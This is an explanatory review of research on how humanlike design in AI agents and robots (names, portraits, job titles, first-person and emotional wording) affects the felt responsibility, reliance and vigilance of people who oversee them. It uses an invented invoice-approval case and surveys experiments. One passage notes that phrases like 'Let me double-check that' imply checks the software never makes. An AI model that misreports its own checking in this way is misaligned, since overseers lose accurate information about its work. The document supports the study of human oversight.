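# Humanlike design and the responsibility felt by people who oversee machines

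## What overseers are asked to do, and what makes a machine seem human

Organisations often let a machine do work on the condition that a person supervises it. That person, called the operator or overseer, checks the machine's output, steps in when something goes wrong and answers for the result. Airlines, power stations and factories have worked this way for decades. The arrangement now extends to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take actions towards a goal, such as changing a database or making a payment, rather than only returning text.

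Designers often give such machines a face, a voice, a name or a job title, and some companies even list AI agents among their staff. Humanlike features can make a machine easier to use, but they may also make operators feel less responsible for its work and check it less carefully.

In an invented case, a finance manager approves payments to suppliers. Software reads each incoming invoice, compares it with the order, fills in the amount and the supplier's bank account, and queues the payment. No money leaves until the manager clicks "approve". In one version, the screen is headed "Invoice tool" and an entry reads "14 lines matched". In the other, the same entry comes from "Robin, Accounts Payable Associate", beside a portrait of a smiling face, and reads "I've matched all 14 lines and I'm happy with this one." Both versions run the same code and make the same mistakes. One morning a fraudster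 sends an invoice in a real supplier's name with a different account number, and the software queues it like any other.

### The operator's duties

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that somebody has to assign the role, so a colleague who happens to glance at a payment queue is not overseeing it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. By that standard, signing every payment is poor oversight if false payments still go out.

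In the invoice case, the manager watches the queue and has to detect when an account number differs from last month's. The manager then judges whether the change is suspicious, since suppliers do change banks and most changes are innocent. If it looks wrong, the manager intervenes by rejecting the payment, calling the supplier or having the software switched off. Afterwards the manager answers for what happened, perhaps to a director or an auditor. This last duty is accountability, which means being liable to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, whatever one feels about it.

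Gaube and colleagues point out that, to intervene, overseers need enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) uses the term "causal power" for the second requirement. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives someone responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A manager with 400 payments to clear before noon and no access to supplier records is in roughly that position. If that manager reports feeling hardly responsible, the feeling may accurately reflect how little control the job allows, whatever name the machine has been given.

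In the invoice case the overseer is also the user, but the two can be different people. *Secure human oversight of AI* gives the example of a patient who talks to a mental health chatbot while trained staff monitor the exchange for signs of danger. A designer may have chosen the chatbot's warm manner only for the patient, but the staff read the same words.

The manager's click is a human-in-the-loop safeguard, meaning that a person must review or approve a system's action before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this person a "gate" because the process produces no effective output without the human contribution. A mandatory sign-off counts, even if it has become routine. They compare a human on the loop to a switch, because the system runs by default and the person can stop or redirect it. If the software paid every invoice at five o'clock unless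 the manager objected, a manager who went home early would release all the payments, whereas under the approval rule they would all be held up.

An approval gate ensures only that someone clicks. Baum and Laux say that a person in the right position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use that position effectively. They also distinguish between forming a judgment independently of the system and forming one through it, which is important for checking. A manager who opens the original invoice and looks up the supplier's account can judge the payment without relying on the software. If the manager reads only Robin's note, the judgment depends on the software, though the approval looks identical in the log.

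The human oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act makes some of these duties law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, monitor them, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 14 does not mention names, faces or voices. The rule takes effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. Software that pays suppliers would probably fall outside both groups.

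The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments. It also warns that overseers "may be influenced by anthropomorphic design", but only in part of one sentence and without citing a supporting study.

### The design and the user's response

Anthropomorphic design gives a machine features that suggest a person. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human qualities to the machine, which such a design may or may not produce. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes how a system is presented from how people interpret it. Robin's portrait is an example of anthropomorphic design, and the manager would be anthropomorphizing Robin if they came to think that Robin "would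 have noticed" a wrong account number.

People can attribute human qualities to a machine whether or not it has a humanlike design, and such a design doesn't guarantee that they will. The manager who helped to install the software may see Robin as just a database with a humanlike surface, while someone using the plain invoice tool may complain that it is being stubborn today. *Anthropomorphism* (Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2015) lists influences on this attribution besides a robot's appearance, including how the robot behaves, its social relationship to the person, and the observer's own motivation, background and age.

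Researchers have often used one word for both a machine's humanlike features and the human qualities people attribute to it. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, argue that this makes it hard to tell which of the two causes a reported effect. In their account, features prompt a first attribution, which affects how people interpret the machine's behaviour, and the behaviour then strengthens or corrects the attribution. They imagine a robot with eyes that backs away when someone approaches. One person concludes that it is frightened and another that it is being polite, while an engineer who knows that the eyes are decorative may conclude neither.

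An experimenter who adds a face has therefore changed the design, but needs a separate measure to learn whether participants saw anything human in it. One common measure is mind perception, or crediting something with a mind. It usually has two parts, agency (planning and acting) and experience (feeling). The manager, for example, might well think that Robin plans competently but feels nothing. Without such a measure, a null result is hard to interpret, because the face may have failed to suggest a person, or it may have suggested one without affecting the operator's work.

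### Kinds of humanlike cue

*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) classifies the humanlike cues in AI systems as perceptual, linguistic, behavioural or cognitive, and each kind ranges from weak to strong. For people who supervise machines at work, a slightly different division is more useful.

A machine's body and face can look slightly human, with two dots that suggest eyes, or very human, as in androids with lifelike facial detail. Software has no body, so designers give it a drawn avatar or a photograph.

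**Voice.** Synthetic speech can suggest an age, a sex or a mood, and a system can have a voice without having a face.

**First-person and emotional language.** *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of expression that can make machine-written text seem human, based on 395 examples. They include claims to an identity and hints that the system could be hurt. Robin's short note combines two cues, since "I've matched" refers to a self and "I'm happy" reports a feeling. Other phrases suggest thinking, such as "Let me double-check that". This phrase implies a second check whether or not the software makes one, which is unhelpful when the reader has to decide how much more checking to do.

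**Name and persona.** *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) called its chatbot either "bot#156" or "David". A persona adds a consistent character to the name, and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations.

**Social role.** A job title or an entry in the staff directory gives the machine a place among colleagues. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, Borges and Gill (2026) argue that researchers have concentrated on what appears inside the chat window and neglected the agent's place in the user's life, such as whether it has its own phone number, shares a group chat with the user's friends, or remains a contact from one day to the next. They think this placement is now the decisive factor in turning a tool into something people relate to. Their evidence comes from two months' use of an assistant that Borges built and from twelve interviews, and they leave controlled experiments to future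 work.

No single experiment covers all of this. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* independently varied a chatbot's picture (a computer or a human photograph), name, and communication style, producing eight versions, but it did not test a body or a place on a team. Phillips and de Visser write that some robot researchers pick a few existing robots to represent "mechanical" and "humanlike", while others alter one feature, often the face. Whole robots differ in many ways at once, and those labeled "humanlike" can have very different features. Findings about one feature, such as a face, may also be of little use in predicting the effects of another, such as a job title.

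The two versions of the invoice software have this problem too. Robin differs from the invoice tool in name, portrait, wording and title, so if managers caught fewer false invoices with Robin, nobody could say which difference was responsible. The title "Accounts Payable Associate" also describes a range of duties. A manager might check less because they assume an associate verifies bank details, but they might assume the same of software plainly called an "invoice and bank-detail checker".

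### Five outcomes that can come apart

People who worry that humanlike machines weaken oversight may have any of several effects in mind, and each calls for its own measurement.

| Outcome | Meaning | How to measure it in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | How far operators themselves regard the outcome as theirs to secure and answer for | Ask the manager to rate "I felt responsible for these payments" |
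| Blame attribution | How someone divides fault for a bad outcome among people, organisations and machines | Ask the manager, or a stranger who reads about the case, to divide the fault for the lost money |
| Sense of agency | The feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events | Ask how far the manager felt in control of what left the account |
| Reliance | How far the operator goes along with the machine's output | Count the payments that the manager approves unchanged |
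| Vigilance | Sustained attention to a system in order to notice rare faults | Plant false invoices and count how many the manager catches |

The manager may feel fully responsible and still miss the fraud. A conscientious manager might read every entry and be willing to defend every approval, but skim a long account number because the supplier's name is familiar. A questionnaire would not reveal the problem. Conversely, a manager who regards the payments as Robin's business and feels little stake in them might spot the new number because that supplier rang about its account the day before.

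After the money is gone, the director may blame only the manager, while the manager blames the company that sold the software. These opinions don't change who is accountable under the firm's rules or show how carefully anyone looked at the invoice. The sense of agency can also differ from responsibility. A manager who has to approve whatever the purchasing department has agreed to may feel little control over the payments but still accept that answering for them is part of the job.

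Reliance and vigilance are the easiest to confuse. If 99 payments in 100 are correct, a manager who opens every invoice and a manager who opens none will both approve nearly everything. Their decisions can differ only on the faulty one, so experimenters plant faults and count how many the overseer catches.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) measured both how responsible people felt and how well they checked a robot's work on circuit-board inspection. Participants rated the statement "I felt responsible for the task" on a seven-point scale. The robot had left five defects unmarked, and the researchers counted how many each participant found. Researchers who collect only the rating cannot tell whether people check less carefully.

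Four more terms describe ways that checking or responsibility can weaken. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Occasional checks can be sensible if the system almost never errs. The manager becomes complacent when, after three quiet months, they start approving without looking, even though the software still makes a costly mistake every few weeks.

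Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, the manager does not look up the bank details because the entry lists them as in order. Article 14 and the IMDA framework use the term more loosely, to mean over-reliance in general.

Diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less responsible when others could also act. Social loafing means that people put less effort into a task when they do it with others than when they do it alone. A manager who knows that a colleague in treasury also reviews large payments might feel less responsible for them, read them less closely, or both.

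Complacency and automation bias can arise without humanlike features, even when the machine is just a plain screen of figures. Diffusion of responsibility and social loafing are ideas from the study of human groups, and both involve somebody else who shares the work. Humanlike design might make a difference here if "Robin" can count as somebody when "Invoice tool" would not.

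## Why a humanlike machine might lower or raise an overseer's sense of responsibility

Researchers have proposed several reasons why Robin's name, portrait and job title could make the finance manager feel less responsible for a payment. Most of these ideas come from studies of how people treat each other, and each needs at least one further assumption before it applies to software. Other researchers start from equally plausible assumptions and expect the manager to feel more responsible.

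### Blaming a machine that seems to have a mind

People tend to blame whoever they think could have planned and controlled an action. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked website visitors to compare pairs of 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In 2,399 completed surveys, judgments of 18 mental capacities fell along two dimensions, agency and experience. The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for experience). These characters differ much more than two versions of an invoice program would, so the correlations are a rough guide to how people would judge the two versions.

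Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) add that nobody can observe another mind directly, so people have to base moral judgments on the minds they perceive. On that view, the manager can blame Robin even if the software plans nothing.

The way a machine fails also matters. Bernard Weiner's theory of social conduct holds that people blame others for failures they could have controlled. They sympathize with a student who fails after studying hard but blame one who went to a party instead. To test whether this applies to machines, van der Woerdt and Haselager, in *When robots appear to have a mind*, showed 63 people videos of a small humanoid robot failing at simple tasks. In one version, a toy giraffe slipped from the robot's hands on the way to a box, and in the other, the robot threw the giraffe away. Viewers credited the robot with more agency when it seemed not to try (2.80 against 2.12 on a five-point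 scale), but the effect on responsibility was weaker. Robin's wording could have a similar effect. A bad match after "I've matched all 14 lines and I'm happy with this one" may look like carelessness, whereas the same mistake after "14 lines matched" looks like a program fault.

A manager quoted in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, works with an AI agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

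But blaming Kevin need not make anyone feel less responsible, because a manager can think that both the agent and the person who approved its work were at fault. People also blame machines that have no apparent mind. Van der Woerdt and Haselager point out that players in earlier experiments blamed ordinary computers when they lost a game and took the credit when they won. Self-serving bias, the habit of taking credit for success and finding other causes for failure, explains this better than a perceived mind does.

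### Somebody else who could have acted

In the 1960s John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were slower to help in an emergency when they believed others were present. *Social Agency as a continuum* connects this bystander effect, along with social loafing, to a weaker sense of agency. People feel less in control of what happens when others could also act.

*Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) tested that connection with a balloon that inflated on a screen. Participants lost a few points if they pressed a button to stop it and many more if it burst. In half the rounds, a second player, whose avatar appeared beside the participant's, could press the button instead. The researchers analysed only rounds in which the participant stopped the balloon, so the second player had done nothing and the participant had as much control over the result as when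 playing alone. The 20 participants still rated their control about half a point lower on an eight-point scale when the other player was there.

Beyer and colleagues suggest that people think about what the other player might do, which makes it harder to decide when to act. The action then feels less like their own, and they pay less attention to its result. Brain scans partly supported this explanation. Several regions that researchers associate with thinking about other minds were more active in the shared rounds, and in one of them, the precuneus, greater activity correlated with lower ratings of control.

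This would affect the finance manager only if Robin seemed like someone whose intentions are worth guessing, and a face and a first-person voice might help with that. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on the sense of agency, cites evidence that a robot's presence lowers that sense much as another person's does. An approval gate is only loosely comparable, though, because the second player could press the same button as the participant, while Robin can't approve a payment. Robin could have noticed the wrong account number, but that would matter only if the manager believed Robin was looking for one.

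Some evidence points the other way. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues, 2022), people reported when they or a humanoid robot, iCub, had performed an action. Distortions in these time estimates are an indirect measure of the sense of agency. Participants showed some sense of agency over the robot's actions as well as their own, and those more inclined to attribute intentions to robots showed more. By the same reasoning, a manager who thinks of Robin as a partner might feel that Robin's payments are partly their own work.

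### A colleague's work and one's own

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) argues that labeling an AI a tool or an employee can change who managers think is responsible for the same output. Managers who think a tool produced a draft treat it as an input to their own work, like a total in a spreadsheet they made, and expect to verify it. If they think an "AI employee" produced it, they see themselves as supervising someone else's work, and mistakes seem to belong to the producer, just as a junior colleague's report belongs first to the colleague even when a manager signs it.

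Wiles and colleagues describe a similar invoice agent, named Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews and whose payments also need a manager's approval. They use the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to approve, and real authority, the control that comes from having the information and taking the initiative. The manager keeps formal authority, but calling the software an employee may shift some real authority to it by making the manager more willing to follow its recommendations.

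A human subordinate who makes a mistake can receive a warning, training or a different job. An organisation can't discipline the AI agent Heath Ledger in any comparable way, so no one bears the responsibility that managers mentally pass to it. Wiles and colleagues call this gap between who seems responsible and whom the organisation can hold responsible an "accountability wedge". One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". The researchers expect the label "employee" to matter mainly in organisations that have already given AI agents formal roles, since managers elsewhere may dismiss it as marketing.

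Uncertainty over who owns a mistake might also make people more careful. In interviews for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers found it harder to say who owned a mistake once a language model felt like a collaborator, and some responded by delaying or restricting its use. Giving a machine a job title also doesn't change everyone's view of who is accountable for the work. Respondents in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) explained why they gave certain qualities lower priority in AI than in human colleagues, and in 59% of the explanations they said that accountability had to remain human.

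Calling the software a "tool" again may not make accountability clear either. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) accepts that "teammate" blurs accountability, but objects that a traditional tool acts only when a person starts it and sets its limits. Software that picks up invoices by itself doesn't fit that description, even if it is labelled a tool on screen.

### Having to justify a decision

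People often examine evidence more carefully when they expect to justify a decision to someone else. Wiles and colleagues take this premise from a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. The manager might imagine the director asking how $1,000 went to the wrong account. With the invoice tool, the manager can only describe what they did. With Robin, the manager might also be tempted to answer that Robin went through the invoice and was happy with it. That answer reduces the pressure to check only if the manager expects the director to accept it.

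Pressure to justify one's views doesn't always improve judgment. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some expected to defend their opinions to another participant. Those who didn't know the other person's politics thought about the issues in a more complex and self-critical way. Those who knew they would face a liberal or a conservative shifted their stated views toward that person's. People who had already committed to a position put their effort into defending it.

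Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps, according to Tetlock, when people answer to an audience they respect, don't know that audience's views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Few approval jobs meet these conditions. A finance manager who knows the director wants the queue empty by noon may respond to accountability by approving payments faster. One who has to explain only payments that have already gone out may get better at justifying payments than at checking them. In such an office, Robin has little careful checking to undermine. The research behind these distinctions is extensive. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016.

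### Politeness and trust towards machines

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in the 1990s that people apply social habits to computers. In an experiment by Nass's group, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when they answered on that computer than when they answered on a different one, much as people are often politer when they assess someone's work to their face.

An overseer may feel slightly rude opening the original invoice after Robin has vouched for it, as if they were redoing a colleague's sums in front of them. Freire and colleagues argue that once people think of a language model as a speaker or an assistant, they readily bring human social expectations to it. Trust could be one of these. When a colleague says "I'm happy with this one", it implies that they checked it and would be embarrassed to be wrong.

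However, the computers in the politeness experiment had no face or name. If people are polite even to plain machines, the manager may already be checking the invoice tool less carefully, and Robin will reduce checking further only if its humanlike features add to that effect. According to Nicholas Epley's theory of anthropomorphism, as summarised by Zlotowski and colleagues, people explain a machine in human terms until they have a better account of how it works, and they do so more when they badly want to explain its behaviour or lack human company. A manager who has used the software for a year should therefore be less susceptible to humanlike features than a new one, though an error that nobody can explain might lead them to explain the software in human terms again.

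### Reasons to expect the opposite

Overseers may check the plain "Invoice tool" less than the humanlike "Robin". The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the assumption that machines are objective, precise and free of the moods and favouritism that affect people. People expect a computer to be right at tasks like matching 14 lines against an order. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, note that aversion to algorithms weakens, and can turn into a preference for them, when a machine clearly suits the job. If overseers make this assumption more about "Invoice tool" than about "Robin", they will scrutinise the humanlike version more. This also complicates the argument about one's own work, because a person may feel entirely responsible for a calculator's answer and still never redo the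 sum by hand.

A humanlike agent may also bring human failings to mind. Colleagues get tired, misread figures and say they have checked things when they haven't. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers reviewed documents most carefully when told that a human had written them, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. If Robin seems enough like a person, the manager might review Robin's work just as carefully. How carefully depends largely on which kind of person comes to mind, because a nervous trainee's work needs more checking than a senior accountant's.

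People may also blame themselves when a failure involves a partner that seems capable. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, had 48 people play a money game with a woman, a small robot and a computer in turn. The researchers falsely told them that earlier players had earned 500 yen, and arranged the partners' choices so that everyone earned less. It was unclear who had caused the disappointing result. The more agency participants saw in the robot after the game, the less they named it, relative to themselves, as the cause. Those who saw more experience in the robot held it more responsible. Neither pattern appeared with the computer.

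This differs from what Gray, Gray and Wegner found, but they asked about characters who had definitely caused a death. When the cause is unclear, people first have to decide who made the mistake, and they may think a partner that plans well is unlikely to have made it. Two humanlike cues in a design could therefore work against each other. A competent manner might lead the manager to look for their own mistake, while "I'm happy" suggests feelings and could make Robin easier to blame. The study is small and its evidence on this point is correlational, so it can't show that changing either cue would shift responsibility.

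Nyilasy and colleagues also expect people to take on more responsibility, but for a different reason. They described a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, and the team was either two people or a person and an AI system. Across four studies, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI, even when they imagined themselves as the human. Nyilasy and colleagues explain the gap by perceived autonomy. They argue that people see the AI as working within limits set by others, and the human as the one who could have chosen differently. Differences in how much mind participants saw in the teammate did not account for the effect.

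None of the four studies compared a plain AI with a humanlike one. If a manager's sense of responsibility depends on how autonomous the machine seems, a manager who sees Robin as rule-following software with a portrait should feel just as responsible as with a plain AI. But a job title that suggests discretion and initiative could make Robin seem more autonomous, and the manager would then feel less responsible and hold the machine more responsible.

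### A simple model of the decision to check

These predictions are easier to compare with some numbers attached. The following model is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose that a person checks an item when

p × d × L × s > c

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the item contains an error, and d is the chance that a check would catch it. L is the loss if the error gets through, s is the share of that loss the person expects to answer for, and c is the time and effort of checking. The left side is the value of a check to the person doing it. In every row below, d is 0.6 and L is $1,000.

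| Version of the software | p | s | c | Value of checking | Does the manager check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice tool | 0.05 | 0.6 | $16 | $18 | Yes |
| Robin, who seems to share responsibility | 0.05 | 0.5 | $16 | $15 | No |
| Robin, who seems to share responsibility but also seems fallible | 0.06 | 0.5 | $16 | $18 | Yes |
| Robin, who seems unusually reliable | 0.04 | 0.6 | $16 | $14.40 | No |
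| Robin, whom it feels rude to check | 0.05 | 0.6 | $19 | $18 | No |

In the second row, the manager expects to answer for half the loss instead of 60% of it, so a $16 check no longer seems worthwhile. In the third row, the manager feels equally little responsibility but suspects one more error in every hundred invoices, and so goes back to checking. An experimenter who only counted checks would see no difference between this Robin and the invoice tool, and might wrongly conclude that the design had no effect on felt responsibility.

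In the fourth row, by contrast, the manager stops checking but feels as responsible as ever, because the change came through trust. Showing this manager how often the software makes mistakes would probably help more than reminding them who is accountable. Responsibility affects checking through s, and trust affects it through p. Blame, diffusion, the colleague's role and the loss of pressure to justify a decision all act mainly through s, although a manager who thinks that Robin would have caught an error is also lowering p. Politeness fits neither route very well, since it makes checking more unpleasant and so raises c.

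Suppose the true error rate is 5% for both versions. The firm bears the whole loss, so each check is worth $30 to it, and it would want the manager to check in all five rows.

If checking costs $16, a fall in s from 0.6 to 0.5 changes the manager's decision only for payments between about $890 and $1,070. With either version, the manager would skip payments below that range and check those above it. Experimenters who plant only very costly errors, or only trivial ones, could therefore find no change in checking even when people feel less responsible.

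The share a person expects to answer for can differ from the share they would really bear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that under European and Indian data protection law, the organisation remains accountable even when an employee approves what a system proposes. It describes a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having lacked the authority or information to prevent it. A low s may be accurate in such a job, but Robin's portrait could also lower s even if the manager's duties, powers and liability stayed the same.

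### Measurements that would separate responsibility from trust

To tell the two routes apart, researchers would need to measure s and p separately and count the planted errors that people catch. They could ask managers how many of the next 100 invoices they expect to be wrong, and how much of the loss they would expect to answer for if a bad payment went through. Without that condition, someone who is sure that nothing will go wrong may report little responsibility simply because they see nothing to answer for, and the trust route would then look like the responsibility route. Researchers should ask both questions before anyone learns the result, since people who have just lost money have a reason to shift the blame.

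Researchers can also hold trust in the software's accuracy steady by showing every manager the same record of five errors per hundred invoices. If the managers believe the record, any remaining difference between Robin and the invoice tool probably has another cause. Keeping s steady is harder, because telling people that they are accountable doesn't ensure that they feel it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator and found no significant effect on that performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever their instructions, were more likely to double-check the automation. These pilots may have been more careful to begin with, so to learn whether felt responsibility causes checking, an experimenter has to change the feeling, confirm that it changed, and then count the errors caught.

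## Experiments in which people work with a robot and rate their own part

Few researchers have had people work with a robot, varied how human it looked and asked the people how responsible they felt. Hinds, Roberts and Jones did this in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (2004), with 292 students in a mock parts depot. For about 20 minutes, each student read out items from a list, and a partner called Chip said which cabinet and drawer held them. The student fetched the parts and put them into a bin on Chip's tray.

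Students worked with Chip, who was a man, a robot dressed as a man, or the same robot in a metal casing. The dressed robot had a face, a full head of hair, a denim shirt and a baseball cap. The metal-cased robot was silver and angular, with no nose, eyelids or mouth. The man who played the human Chip also steered both robots by remote control and spoke for them from the same script. The written instructions made Chip the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor. This gave nine versions of the job, and each student did one.

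The researchers built problems into the task. For example, one drawer held fewer bright green connectors than the list specified. Afterwards, every student received the same scores for the four bins, ranging from 72% to 100%, so that everyone had both success and failure to account for. The students then answered five questions about responsibility on a seven-point scale, including how much they felt ownership of the task and how much a good result had depended on them.

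### Felt responsibility in the parts depot

Students who worked with the humanlike robot rated their responsibility lower (4.64) than those who worked with the machine-like one (5.02). If appearance made no difference, a gap this large would occur in about one experiment in a hundred (p = 0.01). The gap is modest, a little over a third of a standard deviation.

| Partner | Chip as subordinate | Chip as peer | Chip as supervisor | All ranks |
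|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 4.65 | 4.85 | 4.95 | 4.81 |
| Humanlike robot | 4.62 | 4.68 | 4.60 | 4.64 |
| Machine-like robot | 5.24 | 4.92 | 4.88 | 5.02 |

The students whose Chip was a subordinate were in the position closest to an overseer's. Their ratings of their own responsibility differed by 0.62 points between the two robots, more than twice the gap at either of the other ranks. Hinds and colleagues had predicted that people would feel most responsible when working with a machine-like subordinate, because they would treat it as they treat a hammer or a pen. That group scored higher than the other five robot groups combined. However, the researchers did not report a test of whether the effect of appearance depends on rank, so the larger gap among subordinates could still be due to which students happened to be in each group.

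If the theory is right that looking human makes a partner seem able to carry some of the responsibility, then a real man should have lowered the students' sense of responsibility the most. But students felt about as responsible with the man (4.81) as with the two robots on average (4.83). Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so there is no baseline for telling whether the face and baseball cap lowered felt responsibility or the metal casing raised it.

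Hinds and colleagues expected students to identify more with the humanlike robot than with the metal one, so they counted how often students said "we" and "us" on the videotapes, as a sign of feeling like a team. Students said these words slightly less often with the humanlike robot, although the difference could easily be chance. They also asked the metal robot more factual questions (3.45 on average, against 2.58), which might mean that they assumed less shared knowledge with it, but that difference wasn't significant either. The experiment therefore offers little evidence of what caused the effect it found.

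Students gave the humanlike robot more of the credit for what went well (4.50 against 4.13), but blamed the two robots almost equally for mistakes (3.39 and 3.30). Kawai and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing that people blamed the humanlike robot more, which overstates a difference of 0.09 points. Rank had a clearer effect on blame. Students blamed a robot introduced as the supervisor more than one introduced as a peer or a subordinate, and gave it less credit.

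The researchers also used the videotapes to measure reliance. The task contained five awkward moments when Chip had better information, and they counted how often the student failed to ask. Reliance was high with both robots, at 4.60 and 4.42 out of 5, with no significant difference. It had almost no relation to felt responsibility (a correlation of −0.06), so students who felt that the job was theirs were about as likely to consult Chip as those who didn't. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve checking by making operators feel more responsible, though asking a partner for help is not the same as checking a partner's work.

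The experiment provides limited evidence about oversight, partly because its humanlike robot was not very humanlike. When 94 passers-by met one of the two robots in a plaza at Stanford University, they rated the dressed one 3.69 out of 7 for human likeness and the metal one 2.90, both below the middle of the scale. Both robots also had a man's name and voice, so the experiment compared two coverings on a machine that already had some human traits. Hinds and colleagues expected more lifelike robots to produce stronger effects, at least on reliance.

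The students were also cooperating with Chip, not supervising it. The instructions called the robot a "subordinate" for some of them, but no student reviewed finished work or signed anything off. The label had some effect, since students with a subordinate rated their own leadership at 4.54 out of 7, compared with 3.58 for those with a supervisor. But no student had the duty to catch errors that a finance manager has when approving Robin's payments.

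### Robots that act on their own

Designers can also change how independently a robot behaves. *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) compared robots with more and less autonomy. According to Kawai and colleagues, people gave the more autonomous robot more of the credit and the blame, even when its independent behaviour did not directly contribute to the task.

That result concerns how people assign blame, not how responsible they feel, but it suggests that studies of humanlike design need to keep autonomy constant. A program that collects invoices overnight and queues them by itself is more autonomous than one that waits for a command, and a company is more likely to give the first one a name and a job title. If managers then felt less responsible for the named program's payments, the cause could be either its autonomy or its name. The parts depot experiment avoided this problem because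 the same man controlled both robots and followed the same script.

### Games rigged to end in failure

In several Japanese experiments, researchers arrange for a person and a machine to fail together, leave the cause unclear, and ask whose fault it was.

Kawai and colleagues used a money game to link perceived agency to self-blame. In each of ten rounds, the participant and the partner each chose either to ask for more money or to give way. If only one asked, that player received 100 yen and the other received 20. If both asked, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither got anything. The partner asked six times and gave way four times in random order, whatever the participant did, so a participant who credited the robot with clever planning was mistaken.

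The averages from this game are more relevant to humanlike design than the correlations are. Participants rated their own responsibility for the poor result at an average of 4.17 out of 7 after playing with the woman, 4.33 with the robot and 3.88 with the computer, differences that could easily arise by chance. The experimenters described both the robot and the computer as artificial intelligence that could read the participant's face through a camera, but only the robot had a body, nodded, moved its neck and promised to do its best. These cues did not make people feel measurably less responsible, and the average rating was slightly higher with the robot than with the computer.

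Kawai and colleagues measured responsibility by subtracting each person's rating of their own responsibility from their rating of the partner's. People who saw more agency in the robot had lower scores on this measure (a correlation of −0.43). They may have rated the robot as less responsible, themselves as more responsible, or both. Only if they rated themselves as more responsible would the result mean that a capable-looking machine makes its operator feel more responsible.

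Miyake, Kawai and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship between mind perception and responsibility in a collaborative task*, had already reported a similar pattern with a human, a humanoid robot and a computer as partners. People held a partner less responsible for failure if they credited it with abilities that the task required, such as thought. The researchers suggest that people may see such a partner as having tried to make the task succeed. People also held the partner more responsible when their opinion of its mind fell during the task, perhaps because it had disappointed them.

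Neither result has been fully consistent. Kawai and colleagues report that in another early study with the money game, greater perceived agency was associated with less blame for all three partners, but in the 2023 experiment this held only for the robot. The effect of disappointment appeared in 2023 only with the human partner. If that effect does extend to software, an overseer's view of who is at fault could change over time. A manager might excuse Robin's first few errors because Robin seems competent, then blame Robin heavily once that impression has gone.

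Matsui and Koike (2021), in *Who Is to Blame?*, varied the appearance of an on-screen partner. They recruited 319 people online to guess the source of a sound, such as a dropped key or coin, alongside an agent that supposedly made its own guess at the same time. The agent looked like a human, a robot, a dog or an angel, or had no visible form, and every version spoke with a voice from the same software. The game always ended after three rounds, when the agent announced that one of them had made a mistake. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they were for the failure.

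Participants rated their own responsibility at 37 on average with the robot-like agent, 46 with the humanlike one and 53 with the angel. Only the difference between the robot-like agent and the angel was statistically significant. Still, the average was higher with the humanlike agent than with the robot-like one, the reverse of what Hinds and colleagues found. Matsui and Koike explain this by defensive attribution, the idea that people avoid putting much blame on someone who resembles them. Hinds and colleagues had also reasoned from resemblance, but they expected it to make people more willing to share responsibility with the robot.

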